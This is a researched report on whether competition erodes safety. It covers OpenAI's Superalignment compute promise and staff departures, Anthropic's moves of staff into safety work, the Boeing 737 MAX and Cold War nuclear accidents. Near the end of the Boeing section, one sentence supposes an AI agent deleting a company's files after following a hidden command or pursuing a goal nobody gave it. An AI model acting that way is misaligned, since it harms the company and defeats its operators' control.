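Competition can also affect how a developer divides its chips and staff between safety and products. A safety team that is short of either will run fewer tests and have less evidence to justify a delay, even if nobody decides to be less careful. Companies rarely disclose this division, so most of the evidence comes from a dispute over one promise at OpenAI and from people who quit.

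Product pressure isn't the same as competition, though, since even a company without rivals wants revenue.

### The 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

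The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and could grant extra "flex" capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

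It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and the announcement gave no schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect an equal amount each year or 1 to 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this was 100 units, and that OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year after that. It would use 1,500 units over the four years. Giving the effort 20 units would keep the promise with only 1.3 percent of the total.

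Five senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour the commitment (U.S. Senate, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding it over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). He also said that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman described it the same way in a post quoted by NDTV.

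OpenAI said in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports this reading. But it promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and described that work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If all safety work counts towards the 20 percent, OpenAI could meet part of the target with work it was already doing.

The refusals may have had more to do with office politics than with rival companies. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Competition could still have contributed by making chips scarcer, because OpenAI also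 needed them to run ChatGPT and train its next models.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's answer

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. According to CNN (2024), he wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" until he reached a breaking point. He said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models.

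Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then wrote that they didn't yet know when future models would meet their safety bar and that it was fine if this delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 and moved its members to other research groups, saying this would serve the same goals better.

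That explanation may be sincere. Safety researchers who work with the people training a model have more chance to influence it than those in a separate group. Holmes takes this possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but says critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority.

Leike blamed products and didn't mention rivals. Axios made the link to competition when it described OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but Leike's complaint would also fit a company that was only chasing revenue.

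### Others who left OpenAI

The other well-known departures of 2024 had no single cause, at least going by what people said:

| Person | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher | April | He had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle human-level AI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist | May | He wanted to work on a project that was personally meaningful |
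| John Schulman, cofounder | August | He wanted to concentrate on alignment research, and moved to Anthropic to do so |
| Miles Brundage, adviser on readiness for human-level AI | October | He had no time for important research and found it hard to be impartial from inside |

Kokotajlo came closest to blaming competition. That June, he told the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be the first to build human-level AI. Schulman, by contrast, said that lack of support was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment.

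Sutskever's case shows why parting statements are hard to interpret. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, but Fortune (2024) reports that people in the field kept asking what he had seen that made him turn against Altman. A month after leaving, he founded Safe Superintelligence, which he said would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. That suggests such pressure bothered him, although he never gave it as his reason for leaving.

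Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for human-level AI. He wrote that no frontier developer, including OpenAI, was ready, and neither was the world. In his farewell post he also argued that developers are tempted to cut corners because each assumes its rivals will and can't check whether they do. He presented this as a problem for the whole industry, not as his reason for leaving. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports his reasons.

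OpenAI closed the team when Brundage left. According to Quartz, its economists moved under the company's new chief economist and the other members joined other teams. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with Brundage, resigned soon afterwards. She said that with him and the team gone, she could pursue safe AI more effectively from outside.

In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported a third closure, that of the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI had created in September 2024. Its seven members moved to other teams, and its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and to staff, so its closure is weak evidence of how much safety research or testing the company does.

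### Departures from other developers

Reporters have also attributed motives to people who left other companies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023. He told the New York Times that Google had looked after the technology properly until Microsoft's chatbot threatened its search business, and that the competition between the two companies might be impossible to stop. When the article implied that he had left in order to criticise Google, Hinton objected that he had left so he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and said Google had acted very responsibly. He considered competition dangerous but didn't give it as his reason for resigning.

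Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI products. This looks more like a result of product pressure than OpenAI's closures do, because the staff went to a product group. They could continue working on safety there, however.

Former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that the company neglected safety. One of them blamed Elon Musk, saying he saw safety as a form of censorship. If that is right, xAI would have neglected safety even without close rivals.

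Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned the same month. He wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, and that people at Anthropic constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't say where that pressure came from. Competition is one possibility, but his letter was mostly about living by his own values.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, left the company in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. He gave up unvested shares by leaving, which makes his warning more credible. But someone who thinks AI is that dangerous has a reason to stop building it whether or not developers are racing each other.

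### Staff moving towards safety

Anthropic also moved staff towards safety in 2026. In August it transferred about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*, by the end of November it had moved dozens more technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and over 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Most of those who had already moved came from the teams that train and run its models, and the company delayed training its next model at the same time.

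Competition had hardly eased by then. Mathur notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If competition always drew staff away from safety, Anthropic would have been moving people out of safety work. Amodei thinks competition for staff can even help, because when people choose Anthropic for its safety practices, other companies become more interested in those practices. Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic, so their departures didn't necessarily reduce the total amount of safety research.

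Some of this work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Business customers want reliability and privacy, and better security keeps trade secrets from rivals as well as dangerous models from criminals. The number of people working on alignment would be more informative, but Anthropic has announced only combined figures. The share of the company that moved is also unclear. If Anthropic employed 5,000 people, for example, 250 would be 5 percent of its staff.

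### How much do departures prove?

People who resign in protest get attention, while people satisfied with their company's safety work seldom announce that they are staying. The number of public complaints also depends on how safe it is to complain. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this and the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and OpenAI later promised not to enforce most of these agreements. An increase in public criticism after that could mean people had become freer to speak, even if conditions inside the company hadn't changed.

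Staff turnover is high throughout the AI industry, but OpenAI seems to have lost too many safety researchers for that to be the whole explanation. Fortune (2024) names eight, including Schulman, who had left by August. Kokotajlo told the magazine that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. At 20 percent annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose six people in a year, and this one lost about 14. But these figures are one former employee's estimate, and the departures were not independent, because colleagues often follow a leader who leaves, as Campbell did. People outside safety were leaving too, including McGrew and Murati, who had helped decide on the Superalignment team's requests and who both resigned in September 2024.

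The evidence from OpenAI supports the claim that its safety researchers had trouble getting resources, since several people described the same refusals. It gives much less support to the claim that competition was the reason.

### Better measures

The most useful figures would be the shares of compute and technical staff that each developer gives to safety, measured the same way every quarter. Researchers could then check whether the shares fell after a rival's release, such as R1 or Gemini 3, and recovered once the pressure eased. It would also help to compare how often managers refuse compute requests from safety teams and from other teams, since a chip shortage could raise the refusal rate for everyone.

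No frontier developer appears to publish these shares regularly, and Gan's model of three labs uses an assumed figure. Google DeepMind's main alignment team said in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled while OpenAI's was shrinking. Even so, its share of the company's staff could have fallen if other teams grew faster.

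Developers would also have to agree on what counts as safety. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to give harmful advice but also more pleasant to use. A company could raise its safety share by counting such work as safety, just as OpenAI's broader reading of its 20 percent promise made the promise easier to keep. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, could check how a company classifies its projects without making its plans public. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

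## What does the Boeing 737 MAX show about safety failures with one cause?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing then had to disclose many internal records of how it made risky choices, whereas AI developers have disclosed few. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. The records show in unusual detail how Boeing made several unsafe decisions while trying to catch up with a rival.

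The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's documents and dates are therefore more reliable than its judgments about motive.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing and the European company Airbus make most of the world's large airliners. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that promised up to 15 percent better fuel efficiency. Boeing at first expected to design a new small aircraft instead. James Albaugh, who ran its airliner business, told employees so in January 2011, and said that customers saw little sense in putting new engines on an old aircraft.

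That spring the head of American Airlines phoned Boeing's chief executive to say that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, including 130 A320neos, and committed to 100 of the re-engined 737s that Boeing had by then offered it. Boeing formally launched the 737 MAX in August.

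This is strong evidence that competition caused the decision to update the 737, because Albaugh's statement shows what Boeing had intended only months earlier. Cost also mattered, since an industry analyst estimated that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines about $3 billion. But Boeing had already considered new engines in January and still leaned towards a new aircraft.

### The software and the training

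The 737 sits close to the ground, and the MAX's engines were larger than the previous model's, so Boeing had to mount them higher and further forward. This tended to make the nose rise in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would react in time, and federal guidance is based on a reaction time of about four seconds. But when Boeing tested this in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to react and described the result as "catastrophic".

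In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds to meet a certification requirement, but it didn't repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts failed. The chief project engineer, who approved the change, later told the House Transportation Committee that he hadn't known MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without flight simulator training. This would save money for airlines that already flew 737s. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million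 to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million discount would have taken about 7 to 8 percent of its profit per plane. That loss would have been far from ruinous, but Boeing was promising other customers that they could avoid simulator training too.

The training goal then influenced what Boeing told people about MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee couldn't establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request, but most MAX pilots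 didn't know MCAS existed.

Boeing also delayed disclosing a fault that had no clear connection to its competition with Airbus. Because of a software error, an alert meant to show pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on more than 80 percent of MAX aircraft. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but didn't tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. Even a company without rivals might want to avoid the trouble and embarrassment of correcting such a mistake.

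### Schedule pressure

Managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, with the stated purpose of saving money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests that check whether changes to an aircraft's electronics have broken something that used to work. It also considered cutting 8,000 hours of simulator work and 3,000 hours of support for flight tests.

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf, called authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about what would happen if they reported it. The figures are worrying, but a survey from a single year can't show whether the pressure increased after Airbus launched the A320neo.

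The factory was under pressure too. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned that exhausted employees were making mistakes and suggested stopping production. Boeing increased production instead. The committee found no evidence that production faults contributed to either crash, but Boeing's response clearly shows resistance to pausing. By that summer the MAX was the fastest-selling aircraft in Boeing's history. Late deliveries might have sent some customers to Airbus, but any company with thousands of unfilled orders would have been reluctant to stop.

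### Two crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain didn't record this in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off as Flight 610 with a different crew, and MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times before it crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died, and a diver later died during the recovery work.

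Boeing and the FAA sent pilots warnings that didn't mention MCAS by name. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

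The FAA accepted a risk that was enormous by the standards of modern aviation, on behalf of passengers who didn't know about it, though its estimate may have seemed to leave enough time for a fix. If the fleet flew for 30 years, for example, 15 crashes would mean one every two years on average. At a steady rate, the chance of a crash in the three months between the estimate and the Ethiopian accident would have been about 12 percent, and even lower because the fleet was small.

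The decision to keep the MAX in the air is the hardest one in this case to blame on competition. Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid a grounding, but the FAA, which doesn't compete with Airbus, said at the time that it didn't have enough data to ground the aircraft.

### One cause or a chain of decisions?

| Decision | Connection to the race with Airbus | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Update the 737 | Direct: American's order changed Boeing's plan | Lower cost |
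| Avoid simulator training | Fairly direct: it helped Boeing keep its 737 customers | Airlines would want cheap training anyway |
| Add MCAS | Indirect: the larger engines made it necessary | Certification rules on handling |
| Rely on one sensor | Unclear | A wrong assumption about how fast pilots react |
| Leave MCAS out of the manual | Indirect, probably through the training goal | Boeing didn't treat MCAS as critical to safety |
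| Cut test hours | Plausible, through schedule and cost | Pressure for higher profits |
| Keep flying after the first crash | Weak | The FAA's judgment, and the cost of a grounding |

Competition directly influenced at least two of these decisions, and those two led to others. Updating the 737 created the need for MCAS, and avoiding simulator training gave Boeing a reason to play MCAS down. The case therefore involves both a common cause and knock-on effects.

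A single rule might have stopped this chain of events. If the FAA had announced in 2011 that every MAX pilot would need simulator training, Boeing would have lost its main reason for hiding MCAS, even under the same competition from Airbus. Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have designed a new aircraft with room for larger engines, and the chain might never have started, though the new aircraft could have had dangerous faults of its own.

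### Boeing's culture and its regulator

Many former employees date Boeing's decline to 1997, when it merged with another manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas. They told the House Transportation Committee that costs and schedules gradually became more important than engineering. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and became Boeing's president, said in 2004 that he had changed the culture on purpose "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

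Boeing's spending supports this explanation. From 2013 to 2019 it paid $17.4 billion in dividends and spent $43.1 billion buying back shares, together about six times the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. It could easily have afforded 2,000 more hours of testing. The pressure from Airbus to move quickly can't explain why Boeing saved such small amounts on safety while giving so much money to shareholders.

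The 787 Dreamliner, which Boeing designed before the A320neo existed, also had serious problems. Regulators grounded it in 2013 after two battery incidents, and American accident investigators found that Boeing had made faulty safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate. The committee found much the same with the MAX. This suggests that the A320neo wasn't the only cause of the MAX's problems, but it doesn't rule out competition as a cause, because Boeing was also competing with Airbus while it developed the 787.

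Delegation made these problems harder to catch. At least four authorized representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing paid their salaries, so they had a conflict of interest, much like the garages that inspect their own customers' cars. When the FAA reviewed its approval of MCAS in early 2019, its draft report concluded that Boeing had complied with the regulations. Delegation removed one of the main obstacles to acting on the pressure to match Airbus, though it didn't create that pressure.

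Airbus faced the same competition and sold to many of the same airlines, but the A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes, so competition alone was not enough to cause the disaster. Airbus had the advantage of moving first, and larger engines fit more easily under the A320's wings because it stands higher off the ground. The contrast fits the idea that the company that is behind takes more risks, but it fits equally well with Airbus having a more suitable aircraft. Two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

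Two companies were enough, however, to create intense pressure. American Airlines could threaten to leave Boeing because it had one good alternative, Airbus. If this carries over to AI, reducing the number of frontier developers to two wouldn't make them safe as long as customers could easily switch between them.

### After the grounding

China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on March 13, 2019. The plane stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors and no longer activates repeatedly, repaired the alert, and accepted simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS to the FAA and gives the agency more control over the employees who certify aircraft on its behalf.

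Boeing made these changes while still competing with Airbus, which shows that a regulator can correct particular failures without ending the competition. The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, twice the estimated cost of developing a new aircraft. Expecting such a loss would have given Boeing good reason to be careful, but it evidently didn't expect a disaster.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines, but nobody died. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel during a repair, and that nobody had put back four bolts or properly recorded the work. The failure resembled the production problems that Pierson had described in 2018 and was unrelated to MCAS. Boeing had corrected the fatal design, but its factory was still unreliable. Competition may have contributed by keeping up the demand for fast deliveries,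 although Boeing had also lost many experienced workers during the pandemic. The FAA responded by limiting production to 38 MAX aircraft a month.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* uses the MAX as a precedent for what competition does to self-regulation, and argues that the competitive pressure in AI is greater. The comparison is reasonable, but Boeing only partly regulated itself. The FAA had to approve the MAX before airlines could fly it, and could ground it afterwards. No American agency has to approve a frontier AI model before its release. If competition could defeat the safeguards in such a closely regulated industry, it could presumably do more damage in AI, which has fewer safeguards.

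Investigators can also learn more from aviation accidents than they yet can from AI failures. Flight recorders showed what MCAS had done, but even with that evidence, regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash, when its similarity to the first persuaded them to act. The evidence from many AI failures is less clear. An AI agent that deletes a company's files may have misunderstood its instructions, followed a hidden command or pursued a goal that nobody gave it, and the company may never disclose the incident.

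## What does the Cold War show about cutting corners in an arms race?

Unlike Boeing and Airbus, which had to satisfy regulators, the United States and the Soviet Union had no authority above them when they competed over nuclear weapons. Both countries kept many of their accidents secret. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, and *Command and Control* (2013), by the journalist Eric Schlosser, brought the American cases to a wider public. Both books describe many more close calls than the official safety record suggested. Declassified documents help show which risks came from the race and which had other causes.

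### The R-16 explosion

On October 24, 1960, the first R-16, a new Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), exploded on its launch pad at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. The explosion killed 92 people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces. That total includes 74 deaths at the pad recorded on an official list, 16 people who died later from their injuries, and two more bodies that searchers found.

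Nedelin and the missile's designer, Mikhail Yangel, wanted a successful launch in time for the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened:

1. Yangel sent the missile to the launch site in September with many technical problems unsolved.
2. The crew fuelled it on October 23. About 150 people stayed nearby, although the rules required everyone who wasn't essential to leave. The officers in charge of the site didn't feel able to enforce the rules in front of Nedelin.
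3. The missile leaked fuel, and managers decided that the leak was acceptable.
4. A faulty control panel opened the wrong fuel line, so the missile could stay fuelled for only two more days. The head of the launch site later said that his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad, but that his superiors refused.
5. The next day, technicians ran several tests at once with the missile's batteries already on. Someone reset a switch, and the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below it. About 250 people were close by.

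The launch team tested too little, tried to launch too early and refused to pause. These choices led to one another, because fuelling an unready missile created a new deadline.

Rivalry with the United States was only part of the reason. November 7 was a political date, and Yangel was also competing with Sergei Korolev, the designer of the first Soviet ICBM. *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) suggests that the main cause was a safety system distorted by cultural and political values. But when somebody proposed draining the missile, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance to do that in a nuclear war. The official investigators blamed overconfidence and a badly designed control system, and recommended resuming tests that November.

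### Missiles and bombs in a hurry

The US Air Force built factories and bases for its first ICBM, Atlas, while it was still testing the missile. It put the first Atlas on alert in California in October 1959, when test flights still often failed. Explosions during fuelling exercises destroyed four Atlas silos in 1963 and 1964. Another early ICBM, Titan I, wrecked a test silo in December 1960. By 1965 the Air Force had replaced both with missiles that were safer and quicker to launch. By rushing, it had gained only a few years of service from the early missiles, though their liquid oxygen would have been dangerous even without the rush.

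The accident at the centre of Schlosser's book is harder to blame on haste, because Titan II missiles had been in service for 17 years when it happened. In September 1980, a worker in Arkansas dropped a socket that punctured one of the missiles, which later exploded, killing one man.

Bomb design changed quickly too. Crews kept the nuclear material of early bombs in a separate capsule and inserted it before use. In the late 1950s the United States introduced "sealed-pit" weapons with the material already inside. This removed a step that had required a person, much as an AI developer might stop requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. In August 1958 an officer assured President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

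Less than a year later, scientists at Los Alamos found that this confidence was premature. A bomb is "one-point safe" if its conventional explosive can go off at any single point without causing a nuclear explosion. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports that four weapon systems had entered service in 1958 before the laboratory understood that their safety might depend on where the conventional explosion started.

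More than a third of the laboratory's 29 tests of these new designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests, but the military fielded the weapons before the scientists could interpret the results properly. When the warning came in June 1959, the military halted production of some weapons and restricted how crews handled them. It was therefore willing to pause at least some work during an intense race.

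Airborne alert had a more direct connection to the rivalry. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers, kept some of them in the air with nuclear weapons so that a surprise attack on its bases couldn't destroy them all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* reports that regular flights began in 1958 and that SAC had flown more than 6,000 missions by early 1961. SAC put far more bombers in the air during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and reduced the number afterwards, so the risk it took rose and fell with the intensity of the rivalry.

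In January 1961 a bomber on one of these missions broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The break-up pulled out safety pins and began the arming sequence in both. A single switch in its "safe" position kept one bomb from exploding, and switches of that type had failed in other incidents. In the other bomb, the impact turned the switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's electrical contacts.

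A cord attached to the pins had pulled them out. The National Security Archive shows that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, had wanted to remove such cords two years earlier because he thought another arrangement would work better in combat. Removing them might have made the bombs both more ready for combat and safer in a crash, so military pressure didn't always work against safety.

### The missile gap

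Many Americans believed in 1960 that they were losing the missile race. The Soviet Union had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

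American intelligence agencies had little evidence about Soviet missiles, and their estimates differed widely. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 ICBMs by the middle of 1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, point out that the Air Force, which exaggerated the most, was also the service most likely to benefit, since it would get most of the money for new missiles.

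Satellites settled the question. The first successful flight of the CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. In November, a CORONA satellite photographed the R-16's damaged launch pad, according to The Space Review. By September 1961, the agencies put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), though the Air Force said there were about 50. The same document supported earlier estimates of some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, so the Soviet threat was real.

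Bird and Bird conclude that the United States was ahead in ICBMs by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. By then it had responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. Part of the build-up predated the false belief in a missile gap, since Eisenhower had given ICBMs the highest priority in 1955. Correcting that belief didn't reverse the build-up. The new estimates helped the government plan its weapons purchases more sensibly in 1962 and 1963, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. A mistaken belief about an AI rival could have similarly lasting effects.

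The R-16 disaster therefore happened to the side that was actually behind. The Soviet Union then kept developing its new missiles. A longer version of the September estimate, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), counts 39 launch operations at Tyuratam in less than nine months of 1961, with many more failures than before. This fits the idea that a competitor takes more risks when it is behind, but new missiles usually fail often in testing, whoever is ahead.

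Secrecy made this race worse. Khrushchev's boasts worked because Americans couldn't check them. In the simplest version of Armstrong's model, by contrast, learning about rivals' capabilities never makes a race safer.

### Where standards stayed high

Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, well ahead of any Soviet rival, and the programme has never had a reactor accident of the kind that killed sailors on Soviet submarines. A reactor on the Soviet submarine K-19, which had no backup cooling system, lost its coolant in July 1961, and eight of the crew died of radiation poisoning within weeks.

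Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, so he controlled the design of the reactors and the training of the people who ran them. He interviewed officers himself, and his allies in Congress protected him when the Navy wanted him to retire. He stayed for more than three decades, so he had to deal with the results of his decisions. Safety also served the Navy's military aims, because a submarine couldn't fight if its reactor failed, and the crew lived a few metres from it.

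The loss of the submarine *Thresher* in April 1963 shows how much depended on Rickover's authority. The submarine sank with 129 people on board, probably after a seawater pipe burst and the reactor shut down. The Navy had not applied standards as strict as Rickover's reactor standards to the rest of the submarine, and it created a safety programme for the hull and pipes only after the sinking. The arms race had put pressure on every part of the submarine, so competition alone can't explain why some parts were safer than others.

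Coded locks on nuclear weapons also spread while the race was intense. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) dates their arrival to 1960–62, when the United States was placing many weapons in Europe. Members of Congress worried that allied troops or a rogue officer might use one, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. The locks cost little and did not require the United States to cut its arsenal. But the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because it feared a submarine might not receive the code in time.

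One-point safety also became a firm requirement. The weapons laboratories had specialists whose job was to find such faults, and they could argue that safety helped the United States compete. In a 1959 study, Sandia, the laboratory that engineered much of the bombs' safety equipment, warned that an accident could damage military readiness by causing a public reaction, or could even look like the start of a war. In March 1968, the Defense Department set numerical safety standards. According to the National Security Archive, they limited the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million a year for the whole arsenal.

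### Did easing the race improve everything?

If the rivalry was the common cause of these risks, they should have fallen together when it eased. Only the events of 1991 come close to that pattern:

| Change | Was the rivalry easing? | What improved | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Only over testing | The superpowers stopped nuclear tests | Airborne alert and missile programmes grew |
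| Test ban, 1963 | Yes, after the Cuban crisis | Tests in the air, in space and under water stopped | Underground tests and airborne alert continued |
| End of airborne alert, 1968 | Not much | Bombers no longer flew routine missions with nuclear weapons | Bombers stayed ready on the ground |
| Détente, 1970s | Yes | The superpowers limited missile launchers | Both put more warheads on each missile |
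| Reductions of 1991 | Yes, as the Soviet Union was collapsing | Bombers went off alert, and both sides began withdrawing short-range weapons | Many long-range missiles stayed ready to launch |

The moratorium had mixed effects on safety. It gave Los Alamos time to re-examine its old test results, which revealed the one-point problem, but it also ruled out the nuclear tests that a redesign would normally need. The laboratory instead ran 35 tiny experiments with too little nuclear material for a real explosion. One weapon got a safer design quickly only because the laboratory happened to have tested that design before the moratorium, while another had to wait until testing resumed. The technical difficulty was real, though Thorn and Westervelt worked at a weapons laboratory and use the episode to argue against test bans.

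A column in The New Indian Express says the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them reliably. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop either side from developing new weapons.

Accidents did more than diplomacy to end airborne alert. In January 1966, a bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in some of its bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the changes made after the Los Alamos experiments. SAC flew fewer missions after the accident but didn't stop. Two years later, another bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed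 near Thule in Greenland. SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne alert aircraft the next day, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*.

By 1968 the flights also mattered less for deterrence, because missiles in silos and submarines could survive a surprise attack. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had already wanted to end them. The accidents forced SAC to give up flights it needed less than before, even though the Soviet Union was rapidly building more missiles.

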